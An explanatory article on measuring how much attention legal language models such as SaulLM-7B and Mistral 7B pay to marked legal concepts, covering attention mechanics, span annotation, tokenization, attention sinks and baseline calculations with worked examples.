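# Measuring how much attention legal language models pay to legal concepts

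## What attention is and what its share is meant to show

Legal language models are language models that developers have trained further on statutes, judgments, contracts and other legal text. They often score better on legal tests than the general models they started from, but it is hard to tell from the scores what the extra training changed inside the model. One way to look inside is to measure attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other words in a passage while it processes one word. A researcher marks the words that express a legal concept, calculates the share of the model's attention that falls on them, and compares that share between the legal model and the general one.

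That proportion is the attention share, an idea that comes from research on grammar. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) measured how much attention each attention head (one of the parallel units that compute attention) gave to each part of speech in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Nouns received 43% of the attention in one head, compared with an average of 21% across all heads. The hope behind the method is that, just as some heads attend more to nouns, others might attend more to the words that carry a legal rule, and that legal training might strengthen this tendency. How far that hope is justified depends on what attention does in the model.

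### From tokens to attention weights

A decoder language model, the usual design for text generators, processes text from left to right and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer in turn adds to that vector. The running sum is the token's residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, but every layer takes its input from it and adds its result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

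A layer has two main parts. One, the feed-forward network, works on each token separately. The other is attention, and it alone brings in information from other tokens, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, point out. Within a layer several attention heads run side by side, and each computes three vectors from every token's residual stream:

- a query, which stands for the token when it is the one drawing on others;
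- a key, which the head compares with the queries of later tokens and of the token itself;
- a value, the content that passes along if the comparison comes out high.

The head multiplies the query of token *i* with the key of token *j* (a dot product, which grows as the two vectors point the same way) and divides by the square root of the vectors' length, *d*. The result is the attention score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

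$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced this type of model. It divides the dot products because those of long vectors tend to be large, and training makes almost no progress when the inputs to softmax are large. Mistral 7B, the model discussed below, uses vectors of 128 numbers, so the divisor is about 11.3.

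The sums run only over tokens up to and including *i* because of the causal mask. A model learning to predict the next token must not have access to it, so the mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero.

Take the words "notice was given", treat each as one token, and suppose that some head, at the token "given", computes scores of 2, 1 and 0:

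| Token drawn on | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| notice | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| was | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| given | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

The third column adds up to 11.107, and dividing each entry by that sum gives the weights. The head's output at "given" is 0.665 times the value vector of "notice", plus 0.245 times that of "was", plus 0.090 times that of "given". After one more multiplication, the result is added to the residual stream of "given". "Notice" is the first token, so the mask lets it attend only to itself, with a weight of 1.

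Two properties of softmax matter for any comparison of models. First, adding the same amount to every score in the row leaves the weights unchanged, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 give the same weights as scores of 2, 1 and 0. Second, raising one token's score lowers the weight on every other token. If training raised the score of "was" from 1 to 2 and left the other scores unchanged, the weight on "notice" would fall from 0.665 to 0.468.

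If an annotator marks "notice" as the only concept token, the row for "given" puts 0.665 of its weight on the concept. The head's attention share pools these figures over all the rows, after the researcher has dealt with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive heavy attention regardless of their meaning. Mistral 7B, a model with public weights (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), has 32 layers of 32 heads each, so it yields 1,024 shares for a single passage. Groups of four heads use the same keys and values to save memory, but each head has its own queries and therefore its own pattern of attention weights.

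### How a general model becomes a legal one

Federal judges and legal scholars in the United States have begun asking language models how an ordinary speaker would understand the words of a legal text, reasoning that a model trained on so much language must have learned how people use words. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested that assumption in controlled experiments and found that the models' answers were not robust and correlated at best moderately with human judgments on similar questions.

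A correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) gives an example from trade-secret law, where a plaintiff's case is weaker if others could have learned the secret by taking the product apart (reverse engineering). A model may connect a passage with reverse engineering because it has learned that legal concept, or because it has matched a familiar phrase or the commercial setting in which such disputes arise. Which of these it relied on would affect how it handles a case with unusual wording, where a lawyer would most want help.

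Developers usually make a legal model in two stages. In continued pre-training, they train an existing model further on next-token prediction, now using legal text. In instruction fine-tuning, they then train it on examples of requests and good answers. Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) used both stages to build SaulLM-7B from Mistral 7B.

For the first stage, the developers gathered 94 billion tokens of court opinions, legislation, company filings, patents and court transcripts, mostly in English and from the United States, Europe and Australia. Filtering and removing duplicates left about 30 billion. To keep the model from losing its general abilities, they mixed in material from Wikipedia, StackExchange and GitHub, which made up about 2% of the total. They also added general instruction data, which they suspected accounted for much of the base model's strong performance. This stage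 produced SaulLM-7B-Base.

The second stage, which produced SaulLM-7B-Instruct, used 600,000 general instructions on subjects such as mathematics and programming, along with synthetic conversations about legal documents. An instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B wrote both the user's and the assistant's turns in those conversations, working from a real document and facts about it such as its date or the judge's name. Much of the legal explanation in them therefore came from a general model.

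On a revised version of LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, SaulLM-7B-Instruct averaged 0.61, against 0.55 for the best general model of similar size. The legally pre-trained model reached 0.59 when fine-tuned on general instructions alone. But SaulLM-7B-Instruct did worse than Mistral's own instruction-tuned model on tasks that ask for the conclusion of applying a rule to facts. Colombo and colleagues attribute this to the larger role of deduction in those tasks.

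The same group later trained larger models in a similar way, using a legal corpus of more than 400 billion tokens and adding a stage that aligned the models' outputs with human preferences (Colombo, Pires and colleagues, 2024, *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B*). The 7-billion-parameter models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, but they suit a study of attention well because their weights are public and the legal versions have exactly the same architecture as the general one. Every head in SaulLM-7B therefore has a counterpart in Mistral 7B.

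In *Impacts of Continued Legal Pre-Training and IFT on LLMs' Latent Representations*, Ho (2024) measured attention shares in Mistral 7B and both versions of SaulLM-7B to find out whether legal training makes a model rely more on the concepts that lawyers have defined. The test used seven short passages, each containing one marked legal concept, and the effect of legal training differed from concept to concept.

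### Four claims about a legal concept

One of the seven passages comes from India's Industrial Disputes Act, which requires employers to get permission before retrenching workers (ending their employment for reasons other than misconduct). Without permission, the retrenchment counts as illegal from the date on which the "notice of retrenchment was given to the workman". The marked concept is "notice of retrenchment", which Mistral 7B splits into the five tokens *notice*, *of*, *ret*, *rench* and *ment*.

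Now imagine that a model receives this provision and a set of facts. An employer asked for no permission, gave a worker notice on 3 March, and sent him home for good on 2 April. From what date was the retrenchment illegal? The model answers, correctly, 3 March. Someone who says that it "has learned the concept" could mean any of four things:

1. The model attends to the concept's tokens. Some heads put a large share of their weight on "notice of retrenchment".
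2. The model encodes the concept. Its internal activations differ in a consistent way between cases in which an employer gave such notice and cases in which none did.
3. The model's output depends on the concept. Change whether or when the employer gave notice, and the answer changes to match.
4. Legal training taught the model the concept. The general model did not have it before.

An attention share measures how much a model attends to the words for a legal concept, not whether it encodes the concept. A head can attend to a meaningful word for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Vig and Belinkov scored each head in GPT-2 small by how much of its attention linked words in a direct grammatical relation. The head with the highest score, 0.42, attended to the previous token almost regardless of the text. It scored well because neighbouring words in their corpus are grammatically related 42% of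 the time. A similar head in a legal model would attend from "of" to "notice" in both "notice of retrenchment" and "notice of the staff picnic".

The gap has a more general reason. In the analysis of Elhage and colleagues, an attention head moves information from one token's residual stream to another's. The attention weights determine which tokens the head takes information from, and the value and output matrices separately determine what information it takes. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes attention patterns as showing how information from different tokens' residual streams is combined. A weight of 0.665 on "notice" measures how much of that token's value vector the head passes on. The vector might carry the word's legal sense, or little more than the fact that a noun occurred there.

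A model can also encode a concept without paying much attention to it. Suppose one head in an early layer copies the relevant information from "notice" to "given". Later heads can then get it from "given" without attending to the marked tokens again. The share on "notice of retrenchment" would be low in nearly all of the 1,024 heads, but the model would still use the concept in its answer.

In the example, 3 March is also the first date in the facts, so a model that repeats the first date would give the correct output regardless of how much attention the word "notice" receives or how well the activations register that notice was given. If the dates were listed in the opposite order, that model would answer incorrectly. The review *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) reports more generally that attention weights do not always correspond to a model's behaviour or to the importance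 of an input.

An answer that changes with the facts also doesn't establish that the model encodes the legal concept. A model that follows a crude rule, "give the date closest to the word notice", would answer 3 March and would change its answer correctly when the date of the notice changes. The rule fails if the facts also mention that the employer put up a notice about canteen hours on 1 March. The rule and the legal concept produce the same answers until someone tests a case like that.

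Detecting a concept in a model's activations also has limits. Zhang and Ashley trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to detect 26 fact patterns that matter in trade-secret disputes. In all three models they tried, the probes separated passages with a given pattern from passages without it almost perfectly. So did a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the text, without a language model. The information is present in the activations, but this test doesn't show whether the probes detect the legal pattern or just the vocabulary that usually comes with it, or whether the models use the information when they answer.

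Those three models are also relevant to the claim about training, because none of them had received additional legal training. General models learn some law from their ordinary training data, and Mistral has not disclosed what data it used for Mistral 7B. If SaulLM-7B attends to notice of retrenchment, encodes it and answers from it, all of that could therefore come from Mistral 7B, the model it was built on. Comparing the two models is the obvious check, but a difference between them might not come from the legal text, since SaulLM-7B's training also included encyclopedia articles, computer code and general instructions.

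The inference also fails in the other direction. Training can adjust the feed-forward networks and the value matrices as well as the queries and keys that set the attention weights. A model might learn from thousands of Indian judgments what follows from a notice of retrenchment and store that in its feed-forward networks, while its heads distribute attention much as before.

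## Choosing legal concepts and marking their tokens

The first step determines which tokens count toward the attention share. A researcher chooses a concept, finds passages that express it, marks the words that do so in each one (the span), and identifies the tokens the span covers. Software can identify the tokens, but the other tasks require legal judgment, and different choices can produce different shares from the same model.

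### Seven concepts and their sources

Ho borrowed the seven concepts from earlier research on legal texts. Six come from *Extraction and Classification of Statute Facets using Few-shot Learning* by Pawar, Ali and colleagues (2023), which sorts the components of statutes into types, or facets. The seventh, fact elements, comes from research on Czech theft cases. The table explains each concept with an illustration from the retrenchment example, but only "notice of retrenchment" is a span from Ho's passages.

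| Concept | What it covers | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | a circumstance that triggers a rule | the employer has not asked for permission |
| Definiendum | a term that the statute defines | "retrenchment" |
| Evidence object | a thing that can serve as proof | "notice of retrenchment" |
| Permissible action | something the law allows | retrenching a worker after getting permission |
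| Prohibitory action | something the law forbids | retrenching a worker without permission |
| Role | the capacity in which someone acts | "employer", "workman" |
| Fact elements | the facts of a particular case | the worker got his notice on 3 March |

Each of these concepts covers many things. Wills, invoices and knives can all be evidence objects, so a passage about a notice of retrenchment tests only one kind of evidence object. If a head gives the phrase more attention in SaulLM-7B than in Mistral 7B, legal training may have changed how the model handles evidence objects, notices, the word "retrenchment" or formal English in general. Which of these changed can't be determined from a single passage. If the phrase's share of attention stays the same, the result is just as hard to interpret, because SaulLM-7B may have seen very little Indian labour law, given where its legal text came from.

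The concepts also differ in how much text they take up. In *ANNOTARES*, Schwarz and Strötgen (2026) had annotators label every token in 539 sentences from three German statutes as part of a condition, part of a legal consequence, or neither. Conditions took up 43% of the tokens. A role such as "workman" might take up one or two tokens in a sentence. Raw attention shares would therefore tend to be higher for conditions than for roles, whatever the model had learned.

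Some legal concepts have no fixed wording to mark. One factor in trade-secret law, for example, is that the plaintiff took no security measures. In one passage that Zhang and Ashley used for this factor, a company keeps its specifications on a shared drive "with no access controls"; in another, the plaintiff "took no steps to limit which employees could view the process". The only word these phrases share is "no". A real judgment may contain even less to mark, because it can describe everything a company did with its formula without mentioning security. Zhang and Ashley labelled whole passages, which is enough to train a probe, but an attention share requires a marked span, so it can measure only concepts that a passage expresses in particular words.

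Fact elements come close to this limit. Drápal, Westermann and Savelka (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Support Thematic Analysis in Empirical Legal Studies*, worked with 785 descriptions of thefts from Czech court cases, with a median length of about 780 characters. Law students gave each description one of 14 themes, such as theft in a shop or theft from a car. Each theme applies to a whole description, so anyone who reuses the data to measure attention has to decide which words are the fact elements. Marking every word would make the share of attention 1 in every head of every model.

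### Where a span begins and ends

Even when a concept has its own words, annotators need rules for where each span starts and ends. The guidelines for *IntLawNER* (2026), a dataset of references in international law, split "Article 2(4) of the UN Charter" into two spans, "Article 2(4)" and "the UN Charter", and leave "of" unmarked. They keep a case citation of any length as one span. "Notice of retrenchment" might therefore be two spans if it is split like the article reference, but would be one if it is treated like a case citation.

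Statutes also split concepts into separate parts of a sentence. One sentence in the German data protection act requires an organisation to give its documentation to the Federal Commissioner "on request". Those two words are the condition, and in the German original they interrupt the consequence. Another sentence lets the authorities punish an administrative offence with a fine. The condition is "an administrative offence", and no "if" introduces it.

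Trained annotators disagree about such cases, and how much they disagree depends on the material. Researchers often measure agreement with versions of Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Pairs of annotators on the German statutes scored between 0.83 and 0.94. Their guidelines relied on grammatical cues, which probably helped, and the figures leave out seven sentences that annotators had flagged as unclear. For the *Japanese Tort-case Dataset for Rationale-supported Legal Judgment Prediction* (2023), five annotators, three of them lawyers, received 16 pages of guidelines and reached 0.654. In *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026), agreement ranged from 0.879 for background facts to 0.454 for procedural history, with legal rules at 0.613. Some of that disagreement was only about where a passage started or ended,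 since on another measure agreement on several categories was higher when the researchers compared whole sentences.

An attention share depends a good deal on where the span begins and ends. Attention weights are never negative, so adding words to a span can raise its share but can't lower it, and an annotator who marks longer spans will find higher shares. The choice of boundaries can also hide a difference between two models. Suppose legal training moves 0.03 of a head's attention from "notice" to "given". The share falls by 0.03 if the span is "notice of retrenchment", but doesn't change if the span is "notice of retrenchment was given".

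The usual remedy is to have two people annotate each passage and a third settle their disputes. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) used a specialist in legal argument as the third person. The specialist had to choose one of the labels already proposed, so at least two people had approved every final label. Schwarz and Strötgen left the decision to the lead author, who was also one of the two annotators. The lead author's own annotation prevailed in about four in five disputes, excluding trivial corrections. Neither procedure removes the disagreement, so it makes sense to calculate the share of attention for each annotator's spans as well as for the agreed ones.

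Annotators can also agree on a span but disagree about the concept, and the data won't show it. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) had legal experts mark the facts that justified the outcome of a case, and warns that two experts may mark the same words for different reasons. If one annotator marks "notice of retrenchment" as proof that the worker knew and another marks it as the start of the illegality, their annotations are identical.

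### From words to tokens

Once the span is fixed, mapping it to tokens is mechanical. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can also return the position of each token's first and last characters. If "notice of retrenchment" begins at character 1, it ends at character 22, and the tokens fall within it like this:

| Token | notice | of | ret | rench | ment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
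| Characters | 1–6 | 8–9 | 11–13 | 14–18 | 19–22 |

A script then marks every token that overlaps the span. What remains open is whether all five should count.

General tokenizers often break up legal words because they give single tokens to character sequences that are common in ordinary text. Belew (2025), in *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM*, lists examples from the tokenizer of BERT, an older general model, which splits "habeas" into *ha*, *be*, *as* and "malpractice" into *mal*, *pr*, *actic*, *e*. None of these pieces has the meaning of the whole word. In Mistral 7B, the causal mask also prevents the model from using later pieces when it processes earlier ones. If a word is split into three pieces, starting with *ret* and ending with *ment*, the model has only the first piece at *ret*, and the word could still be "return" or "retirement". All three pieces are available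 only at *ment*.

Models seem to put a split word together at its last token. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found a representation of the whole word there, and Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how it forms. They took words that have a single token in Llama 2 7B, split them artificially, and compared the model's late activations for the split and intact versions. The split *po*, *or* had a similarity of 0.91 to "poor", but *err*, *or* had only 0.48 to "error". They then copied the output of the attention heads in the model's second layer from a successful run into a failed one, which closed 53% of the gap on average. A comparable test on ordinary pairs of words, such as "the cat", closed only 6%.

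In the early layers, much of the attention between the pieces of a word helps assemble the word. When a head at *ment* in "retrenchment" attends to *ret* and *rench*, that attention adds to the concept's share, but a non-legal word like "marmalade" might produce the same effect if the tokenizer split it. Busigin and Pinter found the same process in twelve models. Those that encode position as Mistral 7B does did most of the assembly of two-piece words within one to five layers, and in Llama 2 a third piece added about three more layers.

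This is a reason to calculate the share twice, once for all the pieces of each word and once for only the last piece. A difference between the two that appears only in early layers would suggest that the model is assembling the word rather than processing its legal meaning. The evidence is indirect because Busigin and Pinter needed an intact single-token version of each word for comparison, and "retrenchment" has none in Mistral 7B. It is still unknown whether models assemble words without a single-token version in the same way.

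### One token for a whole citation

Another answer is to change the tokenizer. *HUKUKBERT* (2026) describes a model for Turkish law whose tokenizer was given a list of terms from the Ministry of Justice's legal dictionary, so that each essential term became a single token. *KL3M Tokenizers* (2025) describes tokenizers for legal and financial text that are 9–17% more efficient than one of OpenAI's general tokenizers. General tokenizers tend to break up citations, for example by splitting the "R." in a reference to a federal rule into a letter and a full stop.

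Tseng, Chou and Hsieh (2025), in *LawToken*, tested the effect of turning an entire statute citation into one token. They collected 675 million tokens of Taiwanese court judgments and legislation and selected the 13,083 citations that occurred more than 100 times in the judgments. They trained two versions of Qwen2, a general model, at each of three sizes. In the LawToken version, a citation such as "Road traffic safety regulations, Article 94, Paragraph 3" was one token. The LawBase version kept the original tokenizer, which split a citation into 11.9 tokens on average.

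Both models had to supply missing citations from the full judgment, from the preceding sentence alone, or from the text of the article. A prediction counted only if the statute and the number were both right. The table gives recall (the share of true citations the model found) and then precision (the share of its predictions that were correct) on 1,000 examples of each task. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, had no special training and received one worked example.

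| Model | Full judgment | Preceding sentence | Text of the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawToken, 1.5 billion parameters | 55% / 67% | 44% / 22% | 8% / 2% |
| LawBase, 1.5 billion | 31% / 42% | 20% / 11% | 5% / 1% |
| LawToken, 7 billion | 53% / 65% | 46% / 22% | 9% / 2% |
| LawBase, 7 billion | 21% / 30% | 18% / 9% | 5% / 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% / 41% | 3% / 2% | 1% / 1% |

LawToken outperformed LawBase in every comparison, though both were poor at naming an article from its text. The gap narrowed when Tseng and colleagues asked only for the right statute, which means much of LawBase's difficulty was with article numbers. Depending on model size, between 6.6% and 8.2% of the distinct citations LawBase produced did not exist.

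To find out why, they compared the models' activations at each citation with a numerical summary of the cited article's text. In the early layers, LawToken's single token matched the article better than the last token of LawBase's citation. By the final layers, the two matched it about equally well, because LawBase had picked up the missing information from the surrounding text. Within LawBase's citations, the match got worse at the article number. A token like "94" appears in citations of many different statutes, so on its own it carries little information about any of them.

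The experiment compared activations and probabilities, so it bears on attention only indirectly. When a citation is split into twelve tokens, its share of attention combines attention to the statute's name, which is informative, with attention to a number that is nearly uninformative. Using a single token for the citation avoids that mixture, but the token can't be added to a finished model just to measure attention, because the model has to learn what the token means and that training changes the model. A share for one token is also hard to compare with a share for twelve. Belew compared a general model with three legal ones, two of which had their own vocabularies, and traced most of the difference in their behaviour to the tokenizers. Mistral 7B and SaulLM-7B split text in the same way, so a comparison between them avoids this problem, though both still split "retrenchment" into three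 pieces.

### Controls to prepare before measuring

One passage cannot separate a concept from its wording, so the first step is to collect more passages. For the retrenchment notice, some should use the statutory phrase and others should say that the employer wrote to tell the worker his job would end. They should also vary in length, sentence order and kind of business. Having many passages isn't enough, however, because Zhang and Ashley had more than 200 for each of their factors, and the factor could still be identified from the wording alone.

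They recommend adding passages that keep the wording but change the legal facts, such as having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures. A similar passage for retrenchment could describe an employer who drafts a notice of retrenchment but never gives it to the worker. All five tokens would be present, but no notice would have been given. The researcher can also use "retrenchment" in another sense, to mean an inner line of defence in a fortress. If legal training raises the share of attention by the same amount in the statute and both of these passages, the model has probably become more responsive to the word, whether or not the concept is present.

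Control spans, which are unrelated to the concept, show how much attention any similar stretch of text would get. They need to match the concept span in length in tokens, including the number of pieces in each word. They also need to match it in position, because the causal mask lets more tokens attend to early tokens than to late ones. In a passage of 100 tokens, 91 can attend to the tenth token and only 11 to the ninetieth. The words in both spans should also be about equally common in ordinary text, or the comparison may only show that the model treats rare words differently. Schwarz and Strötgen did something similar with whole sentences when they chose samples from two further statutes to match the first in word counts and frequencies.

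The easiest way to match position is to replace "notice of retrenchment" with a control phrase in the same sentence, so that the statute refers to the date on which some other object "was given to the workman". The control phrase should be as rare as the original and split into the same number of tokens. The altered sentence may be legally absurd, and the absurdity could itself attract the model's attention, so a second control span from an unaltered passage is a useful check.

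Researchers should finalise all these spans before looking at the attention weights. With 1,024 heads to choose from, a researcher who adjusts the boundaries afterwards will almost certainly find a head that seems to attend strongly to the concept.

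## Computing the attention share

Once annotators have marked the concept tokens, the researcher runs each passage through the model, records every head's attention weights, and adds up the weights that fall on the marked tokens. The harder steps are deciding how to handle tokens that take most of a head's attention but contribute almost nothing to its output, and estimating what share the concept would have received anyway.

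### The formula

Vig and Belinkov wrote their formula for parts of speech. With concept tokens in place of nouns or verbs, it becomes:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{\text{passages}} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \le i} c_j\, \alpha_{i,j}}{\sum_{\text{passages}} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}}$$

- The outer sum runs over all the passages in the collection, and *i* runs over the tokens in each passage.
- α is the attention weight on token *j* in the row for token *i*, and *j* stops at *i* because of the causal mask.
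- *c* is 1 if token *j* belongs to the concept and 0 if it doesn't.

The numerator sums the attention weight on the concept, and the denominator sums all the attention weight. Every row of weights sums to one, so the denominator equals the number of tokens in the collection if the researcher excludes nothing. The formula describes a single head, so the researcher repeats it for each one. Applying the test to token *i* instead of token *j* gives the share of a head's attention that comes *from* a kind of token, which Vig and Belinkov also calculated.

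They applied the formula to 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. Besides the head that favoured nouns (43%, against a mean of 21%), they found that 13 of the 16 parts of speech had at least one head with more than double the mean share. The five heads that attended most to proper nouns were all in the last three of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, while the five that attended most to determiners (words like "the") were all in the first four.

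All of these figures exclude the first token of each sentence, which received 57% of the attention on average and over 97% in some heads, whatever the word was. The nouns' 43% is therefore a share of the remaining attention, which in the average head was less than half of the total. The mean of 21% shows that one head differs from the others, but not whether heads in general favour nouns. Heads that spread their attention evenly would also give nouns about 21% if roughly a fifth of the tokens in the text were nouns.

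### Why the first token gets so much

The first token is the usual attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, defines a sink as a token that receives an extremely large amount of attention but carries little information. A word that gets a lot of attention because the sentence's meaning depends on it is not a sink.

The common explanation starts with softmax, which forces each row of attention weights to sum to one. If a head links pronouns to names and the current token is a comma, no earlier token is relevant, but the head still has to put its full weight somewhere. *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls this attention underload. The first token is a convenient place for the unwanted weight because every later token can attend to it. Its value vector also varies much less than those of other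 tokens, so a head that attends to it adds little to the residual stream.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced how GPT-2 does this. They ran 300 short texts (ordinary language, mathematics and computer code, each cut to 40 tokens) through the model and found that the average attention weight on the first position was 56% in layers 4 to 11 of its twelve layers. The figure stayed at 56% when they erased the vector for the first word and left only the information about its position. It fell below 2% when they kept the word but gave it the positional information of the second token. The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends on the token's position and hardly at all on which token it is.

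That finding doesn't apply directly to Mistral 7B. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's vector, whereas Mistral 7B encodes position by rotating queries and keys. Fu and colleagues gave several models a text of one repeated word. GPT-2 kept its sink, but Llama 2, which encodes position as Mistral 7B does, lost its sink and spread its attention smoothly. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that each part of the mechanism they found in GPT-2 is missing from at least one other model that still has a sink, so different architectures must produce sinks in different ways.

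The attention share can depend on which token comes first. Mistral 7B's tokenizer normally puts a special marker before the text, and this marker serves as the sink. If the researcher's script omits the marker, the first real word may become the sink instead. In a passage that opens with "notice of retrenchment", that word would be "notice", and the share would be very large for reasons unrelated to employment law. Both models in a comparison should therefore receive the same marker.

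### Sinks further into the passage

Removing the first token may not be enough. According to Su and colleagues, sinks in language models also form on strong delimiters, such as full stops and line breaks, and on words with little meaning of their own. Statutes contain many of both. Ho filtered out punctuation partly for this reason, but that doesn't remove words like "of", which is one of the five concept tokens in "notice of retrenchment".

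Attention sinks other than the first token make the problem harder. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 11 families of models on long chains of mathematical reasoning and found sinks that form in the middle layers, last for 2 to 22 layers, and can occur at any position. In one model, DeepSeek-14B, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of a text were unremarkable until layer 22, whose feed-forward network turned them into sinks. These uninformative tokens drew less attention than the first token, but still a significant amount. The first token was weakest as a sink in the middle layers, where the new sinks appeared, and Wong and colleagues suggest that the new sinks may compensate for this.

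These secondary sinks appeared in several generations of Qwen models but not in CodeLlama or in Mathstral, a mathematics model derived from Mistral 7B. Their absence from Mathstral is mildly reassuring for a study of Mistral 7B, though the texts were mathematical, not legal. Further training seems able to create secondary sinks, which matters more for a comparison. The small Qwen2 models had very weak ones or none, and the versions with extra training on mathematics had clearer ones. If legal training did something similar to a token inside or next to a marked span, the attention share would change in the middle layers, and that change could easily be mistaken for a sign of legal learning.

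So the researcher has to look for sinks in each passage instead of assuming where they are. Su and colleagues formally define a sink as a token whose total received weight exceeds the average token's total by some large factor, and they give 1,000 as an example. That factor is too high for short passages. Each row sums to 1, so the average total is exactly 1, and no token in a passage of *n* tokens can receive more than *n*. A passage of 1,000 tokens or fewer therefore can't contain a sink by that standard, and the researcher has to choose a lower factor. Wong and colleagues used a test that doesn't depend on the length of the text. They counted a token as a sink if the cosine similarity between its residual stream and the first token's was above 0.95, where 1 means that the two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

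### Leaving out the sink

Suppose a passage has five tokens: a start marker, "the", "notice", "of" and "termination". The last three are marked as the concept, and one head produces these weights. Each row is for the token the head is processing, and each column is for the token it attends to.

| | start | the | notice | of | termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | 1 | | | | |
| **the** | 0.9 | 0.1 | | | |
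| **notice** | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | | |
| **of** | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.05 | |
| **termination** | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The three concept columns sum to 0.65, 0.10 and 0.05, for a total of 0.80. All the weights add up to 5, so the concept's share is 0.80 / 5 = 0.16. Most of the rest is in the first column, which sums to 3.9. If the researcher leaves that column out, as Vig and Belinkov did, only 1.1 remains, and the share becomes 0.80 / 1.1 = 0.73. Leaving it out therefore makes a head that seemed to give the concept little attention appear to focus mostly on it.

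A less obvious weakness of the filtered share is that it can change even when no row redistributes its attention among the non-start tokens. Suppose training changes only the row for "the", moving its weights on the start marker and on "the" itself from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5. The concept still receives 0.80, but the total outside the first column grows from 1.1 to 1.5, so the filtered share drops from 0.73 to 0.53. The changed row has only one non-start token, and that token comes before the concept.

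This happens because the pooled calculation is an average of the rows, weighted by the attention each has left after the start marker is excluded. Before the change, the row for "the" had 0.1 of the remaining 1.1, or 9% of the weight. Afterwards it had 0.5 of 1.5, or 33%, and that row always contributes zero to the concept. Vig and Belinkov noticed a milder form of this in GPT-2. In the first layers, where heads gave the first token little attention, every row's remaining attention was close to one. In higher layers, it varied widely between rows.

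The alternative is to rescale each row so that its non-start weights sum to one, find the concept's share in that row, and then average over the rows:

$$\text{row-averaged share} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{i \in R} \frac{\sum_{j \in C,\; j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}}{\sum_{1 < j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}}$$

Here *C* is the set of concept tokens and *R* is the set of included rows. *R* can't contain the row for the start marker because nothing remains of that row. The other four rows give 0, 0.67, 0.88 and 0.83, which average 0.59. Changing the row for "the" makes no difference, since 0.1 and 0.5 both become 1 after rescaling.

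| Calculation | Original weights | After the change to "the" |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Without the start marker, pooled | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Without the start marker, rows rescaled and averaged | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The drawback of averaging is that it magnifies tiny weights. If a row puts 0.98 on the start marker and 0.01 on each of two other tokens, rescaling turns it into an even split. Moving just 0.005 from one token to the other makes the split three to one. Vig and Belinkov had the same problem when they measured how widely each head spread its attention, so they dropped any token that put more than 90% of its weight on the first token. If this filter is used when comparing two models, the comparison should include only the rows kept in both, or the averages will cover different parts of the passage.

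A uniform change in the sink doesn't affect either filtered figure. If training doubled every non-start weight in the table, the concept's share of all weights would double to 0.32, but the filtered shares would stay the same. A sensible report therefore gives the weight on the start marker, the unfiltered share and the row-averaged share.

In the example, all the attention to the concept comes from the rows of the concept's own tokens. For example, "notice" attends to itself and "of" attends to "notice". Some of this attention may only reflect the model combining tokens into words and phrases. To find out whether later tokens also attend to the concept, the researcher can restrict *R* to the tokens after the span, if enough text follows it.

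### Position and the chance baseline

Interpreting a share of 0.59 requires a baseline that accounts for the causal mask, under which tokens can't attend to later ones. The concept's proportion of the text ignores this restriction. Three of the four non-start tokens belong to the concept, so using that proportion would set the chance level at 0.75 and wrongly suggest that the head slightly avoids the concept.

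Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over the non-start tokens it can attend to. In "the notice of termination", the concept "notice of termination" gets 0 at "the", which can attend only to itself, then 1/2 at "notice", 2/3 at "of" and 3/4 at "termination". The row average is 0.48. In "notice of termination given", the concept gets 1 in each of the first three rows, which contain only concept tokens, and 3/4 in the last, so the average is 0.94. The share nearly doubles, even though the concept makes up three of the four tokens in both phrases and the head's attention doesn't depend on content.

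The general formula for this chance baseline replaces the actual weights with a count of the visible tokens:

$$\text{baseline} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{i \in R} \frac{\text{number of concept tokens up to } i}{i - 1}$$

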